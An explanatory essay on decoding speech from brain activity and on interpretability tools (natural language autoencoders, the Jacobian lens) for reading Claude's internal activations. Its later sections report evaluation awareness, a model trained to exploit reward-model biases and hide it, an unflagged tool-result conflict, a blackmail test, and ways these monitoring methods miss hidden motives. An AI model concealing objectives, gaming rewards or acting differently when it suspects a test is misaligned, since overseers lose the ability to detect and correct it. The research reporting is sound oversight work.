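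Other research suggests that both forecasts were partly right. An hour of recording may be enough for a rough decoder, but a good one still takes many hours. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each person helped more than adding people, though it had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data from each. Wang (2025) tested a single decoding framework on recordings from 159 people in four languages and reported that it generalised well between people.

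### Decoding attempted speech and decoding meaning

The part of the brain a decoder uses matters for protecting private thoughts. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns in Neural Speech‐Decoding Research* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) describes how the brain turns a thought into speech in stages. The first stage has only concepts, which involve activity across much of the cortex. Later stages supply words and sounds. Finally, part of the motor cortex sends commands to the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. In a person who speaks English and Chinese, the activity for the concept "woman" should be much the same in both languages, but the motor commands for saying the word will differ.

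Most speech implants record from the motor cortex. Activity there is usually strong only when a person tries to speak, so the decoded words are probably words the person wanted others to hear. Sankaran and Chiong call this communicative intent.

The Texas decoder works from meaning, which the brain processes all the time, including when someone watches a film, listens to another person or thinks privately. This is why Tang and Huth could use silent films to build a language decoder. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) adds evidence of this overlap by showing that decoders trained on both pictures and captions did better than specialised ones at decoding captions and mental imagery. A decoder of meaning therefore can't easily distinguish what people want to say from what they have in mind.

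For now, the decoders that raise this worry are also much less accurate than the implants that help paralysed patients communicate. Sankaran and Chiong cite a 2023 implant that let a paralysed patient produce 78 words a minute. Existing communication aids allow fewer than 15, and ordinary speech runs at 150 to 200. Sankaran and Chiong also cite later systems with near-perfect accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

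Sankaran and Chiong argue against forbidding decoders of meaning and supporting only motor decoders. One reason is that some strokes and other diseases damage the speech motor cortex itself, and those patients may need a decoder that works from an earlier stage. They also note that the motor cortex may not be as private as researchers had thought.

### Implants that pick up inner speech

The evidence for that comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), which studied four people with tiny electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body, and one had had a stroke.

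The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, listened to them and read them silently. In the areas most involved in speech, each word produced a similar pattern in all four cases, though a weaker one when the person wasn't trying to speak. For one participant, a simple program correctly identified 92% of the words she heard and 80% of the words she tried to say aloud. Guessing would get 14% right. Activity in the motor cortex therefore doesn't prove that someone means to speak.

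Kunz and colleagues built a decoder for imagined sentences that showed its output in real time. Three participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. The Texas decoder's error rate was over 90%, but it had to work without surgery, and it decoded stories that people heard.

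There is a good medical reason to decode imagined speech: trying to speak is tiring for people with partial paralysis, and these participants preferred imagining it. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined sentences better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might reveal something its user meant to keep private.

The researchers had asked all of those participants to imagine speech, so they also looked for inner speech that nobody had requested. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember the sequence by silently repeating something like "up, right, up". A program could use activity in her speech area to distinguish between sequences that differed by one arrow. It could not detect the direction when she had only one arrow to remember, or when the sequence appeared as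 a drawing of connected lines, which she could remember as a picture. She still had to move her hand in both of those cases, so the program was probably detecting silent words rather than movement plans. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. The decoder could output only numbers, and it predicted each one independently of those before it, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. Its numbers still tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting in their heads.

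Finally, the researchers asked people to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking about something verbal. Most of the decoded sentences were gibberish, though some contained a plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the sentences because they could not tell whether the output represented what the participants had been thinking.

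The successful tests involved directions and numbers, where the researchers had a good idea which words to expect. With open-ended thinking, they had no short list of likely words and no record of the thoughts to check the output against. Kunz and colleagues say they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. They add that some people's private thoughts may not take the form of definite words, in which case better electrodes in the motor cortex might not help.

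### Can an implant ignore private speech?

Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. The first uses a difference between trying to speak and imagining it. If you average the brain activity for all seven attempted words, and do the same for the seven imagined words, the two averages are quite far apart:

motor-intent direction = average for attempted words − average for imagined words

This difference was about as large as the differences between words, or larger. When the researchers removed it from the recordings, a program could still identify the words fairly well, but it more often confused attempted words with imagined ones. The difference appeared even in a man who could move only his eyes, so it doesn't depend on visible movement.

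The team trained a decoder to ignore imagined speech by labelling imagined sentences as silence and attempted sentences with their correct sounds. The decoder still handled attempted speech just as well, and it produced very little from imagined speech. The team tested it only on existing recordings, so it still needs to be tested in live use.

The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The decoder stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the keyword had been said 98.75% of the time. That figure is consistent with one mistake in 80 attempts, and the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 93%. For someone who wears an implant all day, even a small error rate could mean regular leaks of inner speech.

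Both methods protect users from accidental decoding, but they would do little against someone who controlled the software and wanted to listen. That person could remove the keyword or train the decoder to transcribe imagined speech instead of ignoring it. The need for cooperation also protects people with implants less than it protects everyone else, because they have already had the surgery and provided the training data, and the electrodes stay in place. Their privacy therefore depends much more on who has access to the recordings.

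Sankaran and Chiong suggest that journalists ask whether researchers tested a decoder on signals the person did not intend to communicate. Kunz and colleagues ran this test and found that their decoder could pick up some of those signals. More teams should run it, because an implant with no known failures of this kind may simply not have been tested for them.

### Will these limits last?

Edmund Lalor, a neuroscientist at the University of Rochester who was not involved in the 2023 study, told The Columbian that we are "very, very far away" from quickly reading anybody's mind without their knowledge. In the November 2025 Scientific American article *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*, Huth and Horikawa both say that their methods require the participant's consent and cannot detect private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth says.

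People who fear surveillance can also exaggerate what decoders do, because those who warn about a technology's effects on society tend to assume that it works. Sankaran and Chiong cite a 2023 Vox headline, "Mind‐Reading Technology Has Arrived", which treated an early research result as an established product. They compare this to predictions that consumer genetic testing would lead to designer babies.

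The limits are already weakening, which is a reason to worry now. UT Austin News reported in 2023 that training could not be skipped altogether. That is still true of the Texas decoder, but within two years the training required had fallen from about 16 hours of stories to about an hour of films. Tang has argued since 2023 for policies to protect people before decoders can do "really nefarious things". A good portable scanner would remove another obstacle, although portable systems have so far been poor at recovering sentences.

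People's ability to resist the decoder has changed least, and Airhart's 2025 report describes it in much the same terms as the 2023 announcement. But researchers have tested it only with volunteers who knew what was happening, and a better decoder might need less of a person's attention. A handful of experiments can't show that people will always be able to resist.

Sankaran and Chiong think that assurances from researchers will not be enough for everyone. In the 1970s the US government funded research into brain surgery and electrical stimulation as ways to control urban unrest. Its promoters saw Black prisoners and psychiatric patients, among others, as candidates for psychosurgery. Communities that remember this have reason to ask who will control a decoder, even if its inventors mean well. Another concern is commercial, because few people have severe speech disorders and a company that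 invests heavily in decoding may look for other ways to make money from brain data.

A decoder could also harm someone by being wrong. Its language model can keep the output readable even when the scans contribute nothing, so a failure may not be obvious. Reporters made failure sound easy to spot when they wrote that the Texas decoder produced "gibberish" when people resisted. If the police or an employer believed readable but false output, the suspect would gain little from having successfully hidden their thoughts. This could happen without any further progress in decoding.

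*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026), a reply to Sankaran and Chiong, argues that decoding can violate privacy even though it only interprets brain activity, just as reading somebody's diary is a violation even though it takes interpretation. So saying "it isn't really mind-reading" is a poor answer to a complaint about privacy, though it is often a fair correction to a headline.

Ienca also distinguishes decoding what someone is thinking from using brain data to infer something lasting about them, such as their risk of depression. Such inferences don't require decoding thoughts, and naming animals in your head would probably not prevent them. A speech implant that transcribes only what its user wants to say could still record signs that a disease is getting worse. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* traces several common concerns to the widespread use of brain-recording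 devices rather than to mind-reading.

Ienca proposes that people give informed consent to having their thoughts decoded for a particular purpose. Consent to decoding does not help much with inferences about traits and health, because the person may not have been trying to communicate anything. For those inferences, Ienca would rely on rules like those in data-protection law, which limit the use of data to the purpose it was collected for and require any inference to be necessary and proportionate. Under such rules, a laboratory that had scanned someone watching silent films would need a new justification before using the scans to build a language decoder.

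## Can a model's internal activity be translated into sentences?

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a single activation into a few short passages of English. These passages get the general subject right more often than not, and they have helped researchers find real faults in Claude. But most of their specific details are false, and the training method rewards something other than truth.

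### Features and attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2024 announcement about mapping Claude's mind relied on a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are features, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts of each in this activation. Nearly all the amounts are zero because training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest dictionary had 34 million features, all for the model's middle layer, and was still far from complete.

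The output is a list of unnamed active features. A person or another AI model has to read the passages where a feature is most active and write a label for it. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to a photograph of it. Anthropic reported that when researchers amplified this feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

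That is good evidence for one label, but most labels get a weaker check. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers usually judge a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. This test can't distinguish what a feature does from something that tends to occur alongside it.

Attribution graphs, the tool behind the 2025 announcement, show which features activate which others as the model produces an answer. In an example Anthropic describes, Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas activated before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The swap probably wouldn't have changed the answer this way if the graph had been wrong about the role of the Texas features.

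A graph describes a substitute model, built from more readable parts, that researchers trained to imitate Claude. Šekrst and Geld accept that the test is still meaningful, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. The greater problem is that a person needs hours to analyse every few dozen words, so nobody could do this for a long conversation.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

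An NLA avoids most of this work by producing English directly. It uses three copies of the same language model. The target model supplies the activations and never changes. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The idea is that if the reconstructor succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

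Training repeats these steps, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set out in detail:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. They give the verbaliser a fixed prompt asking for a description, and insert the activation where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
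3. The reconstructor reads the passages, without access to the activation or the original text, and outputs a list of numbers.
4. The training program measures how far this list is from the original activation, and adjusts both the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because training can compare its output with the original activation. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like the ones that gave the best reconstructions.

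An ordinary language model has never received an activation in place of a word, so it responds to one with nonsense at first. The researchers therefore began with what they call a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that stopped at random points and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

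Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its guesses are descriptions of the text. Later training penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those guesses. Some early runs without a warm start began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't require readable English, let alone true statements.

### What the reconstruction score means

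Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3), each made of only two numbers. Their mean is (2, 2), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 1² + 1² = 2. The NLA reconstructs the first as (2.4, 1.4) and the second as (1.2, 2.2). The squared errors are 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, which average 0.6. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. Perfect reconstructions would score 1, and guessing the mean every time would score 0.

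Anthropic's NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. FVE compares lists of numbers, not the truth of the statements, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true.

The score also depends on how varied the activations are. If the texts range from cookery to football, a reconstruction that captures only the topic will be much closer to the original activation than the mean is. Another group of researchers tested Anthropic's released NLAs for three open models on competition mathematics problems. For the smallest model, always guessing the average activation for these problems worked better than the NLA. When the problems differed only in the price of a can of soup, guessing the average beat all three NLAs, although one of them clearly captured some of the differences. A high FVE on general text is therefore weak evidence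 that an NLA can follow the steps of a calculation.

NLAs also take a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips. Once trained, the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, so someone has to choose which tokens to describe, and may choose the wrong ones.

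### Faults that NLAs helped to find

The most convincing results come from descriptions the researchers could check in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

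This led the team to suspect that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the matching replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples. The NLA helped them decide where to look, but its output wasn't proof by itself.

In another case, Claude had to use a tool for a simple sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it, and an attribution graph supported this account. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. A reader who saw only the word "deception" could easily have reached a more alarming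 conclusion.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. The NLA's description of Claude's activation at the end of a couplet's first line mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme Claude was about to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, replaced related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to "mouse" or "house".

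Adding information about mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", so the researchers also ran an experiment that avoided this problem. Claude's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit added nothing about odd numbers.

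Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the edit may simply have worked like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty. On either reading, the description identified something that affected Claude's choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

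### Did Claude know it was being tested?

The result that attracted most attention concerned evaluation awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic reported signs of this in the NLA descriptions for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems for testing AI models. The figure was below 1% for real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. It was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, although Claude never mentioned a test in its written output.

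To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had an AI grader read the NLA's description of each one. A response counted as showing evaluation awareness if the grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. This makes the result very sensitive to mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, about 22% of responses would be counted by mistake (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

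The low figure for real conversations makes errors on that scale unlikely, at least for ordinary chat. A set of 50 programming sessions by Anthropic staff is a closer comparison for SWE-bench. The grader flagged two of them (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, still well below 26%.

The NLA measure also changed in the expected direction when the researchers altered Claude's activations to suggest more or less strongly that it was being tested. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

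So Claude's activations very probably contain information that distinguishes tests from real use. It is harder to establish whether Claude believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a pattern representing artificial prompts or the usual format of a benchmark would have passed all the same checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples of awareness include the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding that it is being tested.

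The method can also miss evaluation awareness. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected suspicion. This was partly because the measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. An NLA result that shows no suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often Claude suspects something.

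### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether an NLA could help find a hidden motive that researchers had planted. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that.

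An AI agent played the auditor. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just find the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned known reward-model biases.

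This is an improvement on a hard task, but the auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had planted it. They trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

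It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had information about the Oxford study. Another group ran controlled experiments on methods for describing activations and found that the descriptions often reflected information in the describing model rather than in the model being examined. The source may not matter to an auditor, but the claim that the NLA read a thought the model was having at that moment depends on the information having come from the activations.

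### How many of the claims are true?

Anyone can check an NLA description's claims about the text Claude was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out such claims from the descriptions for Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text. The examples in the table come from a passage about Korean history.

| Type of claim | Example | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
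| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description might name a historical source from the right country and period, even though the text never mentions that source. Such errors are harder to notice than random mistakes would be. A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

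Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and looking for independent evidence before relying on a finding. This is sensible, but even a theme has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A theme can also come from the text the model is reading instead of the model's opinion of it. In the blackmail test, one description contained the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Blackmail is a form of manipulation, so a description might mention manipulation whether or not Claude suspected the researchers.

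Independent evidence is also hardest to get when people need it most. Researchers can search training data to explain why a model replied in Russian. But Šekrst and Geld note that no comparable record exists of a hidden objective, except in models like the one in the auditing game, where researchers planted the objective themselves.

The 64%, 28% and 24% figures apply only to claims about the text. They don't measure the accuracy of claims about Claude's reasoning, which might be higher or lower.

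### Training an NLA to start with falsehoods

If training for reconstruction rewarded true statements, an NLA that began by making false ones should learn to stop. A separate group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used Anthropic's released code and changed only the guesses in the warm start.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the warm start, the verbaliser ended each description with it. The sentence disappeared before training on reconstruction was 12% complete, probably because descriptions have a maximum length and a sentence that never changes wastes space. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the guesses. Within 200 rounds of training, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. An NLA can evidently unlearn a bias that doesn't help with reconstruction.

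In the most important experiment, Claude's guesses were false statements loosely related to the text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the NLA from this experiment with one that had a normal warm start. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text.

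| Measure | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with falsehoods eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less truthful during training as its reconstructions improved.

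One likely explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which strongly affects the activation at that point. The researchers trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also help if they vary with the subject in a regular way. For example, if the verbaliser always mentioned Portuguese fishing villages when the text was about textile art, the reconstructor could learn that those villages indicate textile art.

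These results may not apply to Claude. The team tested one small and fairly old model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did. Even their normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different graders. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, despite making more true claims, which also fits the conclusion that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a true description.

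Šekrst and Geld reach this conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the words alone, so the reconstruction might be just as good if the explanation about softening bad news were false. They are right about the training score, but that doesn't make the explanations worthless. The experiments with edited descriptions tested some explanations by changing what Claude did, though Anthropic can't do this for every sentence an NLA writes.

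### Do the descriptions reveal how a model reached its answer?

There is good evidence that NLAs read activations and don't just write likely English. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the released NLAs for four open models on word analogies. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and had the verbaliser describe the result, which should resemble "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. No text had produced these combined activations, so the verbaliser couldn't have been repeating a passage the model had read.

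NLAs can also reveal information that a model has but can't readily report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's characteristics, such as their native language. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the advantage may depend on the model being fairly weak.

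Reasoning is harder to recover than topics or single words. In the mathematics test, the models had to answer without writing out their working. On the easier problems, when Gemma answered correctly, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at a way of getting the answer, but only 16% looked like a coherent chain of reasoning. When Gemma answered incorrectly, 14% contained a hint.

Even these hints may be guesses. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem alone, without the activations, and the best of ten gave reconstructions as good as those from the real description. A verbaliser that can identify the problem can also guess how somebody might solve it and present that guess as the model's own reasoning. The J-lens leaves less room for such invention because it lists single words instead of writing sentences.

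A more demanding test is whether a description helps predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, which showed that the original names were misleading and had caused the error.

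They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also consult an NLA did no better than agents with only the conversation, and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

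This is a strong negative result, especially since several of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs. But it covers only two open models. A conversation also contains many clues already, so an NLA may have had little to add. An NLA might still help with behaviour whose cause doesn't appear in the conversation, as it did in the auditing game.

Some of these weaknesses may be fixable. Bazzani and Mossing let the verbaliser use activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, which improved most of their test results. They also added a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the share of true claims rose substantially. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by being vague.

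More training on reconstruction alone did not reliably solve the problem. All the test scores improved at first, but the scores for identifying mathematical methods and a book's historical period later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. The new reward for truth doesn't cover every claim, because the judge checks claims against the text and its likely continuations and is instructed to ignore anything it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state.

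## Can unspoken words be detected inside a model, and do they affect what it does?

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the single words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either next or later on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their best evidence is that changing these words inside the model could change its answers to match. This worked often enough to show that unspoken words affect some of what Claude does, but many attempts failed, and much of Claude's processing doesn't seem to use such words.

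### How the J-lens works

Suppose you nudge one number in an activation up very slightly and let the rest of the model run as usual. The numbers in the last layer will shift a little, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these shifts, each divided by the size of the nudge that caused it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

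Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at token t′, which is the same token or a later one. The symbol ∂ means a very small change. Averaging over the prompts and the pairs of tokens in them gives a single table, J_ℓ, for each layer.

To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens uses this table in place of all the remaining layers:

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

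J_ℓ h_ℓ estimates what the activation will contribute to the last layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W_U is the table the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Researchers then sort the vocabulary by score and read the top of the list.

Averaging separates what a pattern generally helps the model to say from what it leads to in one particular text. Suppose a nudge towards "spider" raises the later score of "spider" by 2 on 500 of the 1,000 prompts, but raises the score of "eight" by 2 only on the ten prompts about counting legs. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.02 for "eight", so the lens will link the pattern to "spider".

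An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. *J-Space* compares the two on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the lens on the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Claude's visible answer just counts to five. As Claude counts, the lens lists words about the count's progress, such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the token Claude is about to write replaces all of these.

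"Consciousness" is less remarkable than it would look in a headline, because the prompt asked an AI model to introspect, and text about AI introspection often mentions consciousness. "Halfway" is more informative because it tracks how far Claude has got. But a list like this can't show whether Claude used either word for anything.

The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of these word patterns, usually up to 25, can account for. The numbers that make up the activation also encode everything else the model is computing, so the J-space isn't stored separately. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

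### Swapping one word for another

Anthropic points out that the J-space could be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. So the researchers tested whether changing the J-space changed Claude's answers.

In one test, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". The researchers exchanged the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" patterns in the activations:

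before: a × Soccer + b × Rugby + everything else

after: b × Soccer + a × Rugby + everything else

Claude then said that it had thought of rugby.

This was a fairly easy test, because the lens is designed to find patterns that make Claude say particular words. It is more surprising if Claude relies on a word it never says. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". In another test, Claude had planned to end a rhyming line with "fight". When the researchers changed the planned word to "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word had affected the one before it.

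Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals, which were the middle step, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. This suggests that Claude used the animal to work out the answer. If the "ant" pattern simply contained a bit of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same layer.

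The researchers also built patterns for the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations from texts that imply the same thing in different ways. About 10% to 15% of each pattern lay in the J-space, but swapping that part alone changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. This is good evidence that the J-space matters more than its share of each pattern suggests.

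In an example from Anthropic's article for general readers, swapping "France" for "China" changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 53%. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. Claude may represent those concepts in a form that the lens misses, or use them without involving the J-space.

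### Tasks that don't use the J-space

Changing a word in the model's activations doesn't affect some tasks, even when the lens clearly detects that word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The table shows the results.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
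| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Claude needs to know the language for all four tasks, but it evidently doesn't get that information from the J-space when it continues the passage. The results were similar across eight passages.

The researchers then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, they removed the ten strongest word patterns from a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But with the widest range of layers suppressed, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5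 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. The researchers' explanation is that Claude no longer had to hold intermediate results in the J-space because it had written them down.

### Holding a thought in mind, and failing to suppress one

The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Claude copied it, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The researchers could check these readings against the correct calculation, which they couldn't do if they had asked someone to picture a beach.

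When researchers told Claude to ignore a topic, that topic appeared in the lens less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have a similar problem when told not to think of a white bear. Blunter instructions, such as "Don't think about X", worked less well.

When Claude failed to suppress a topic, the word "damn" appeared in the lens on 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93%. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the topic. Before the model was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%.

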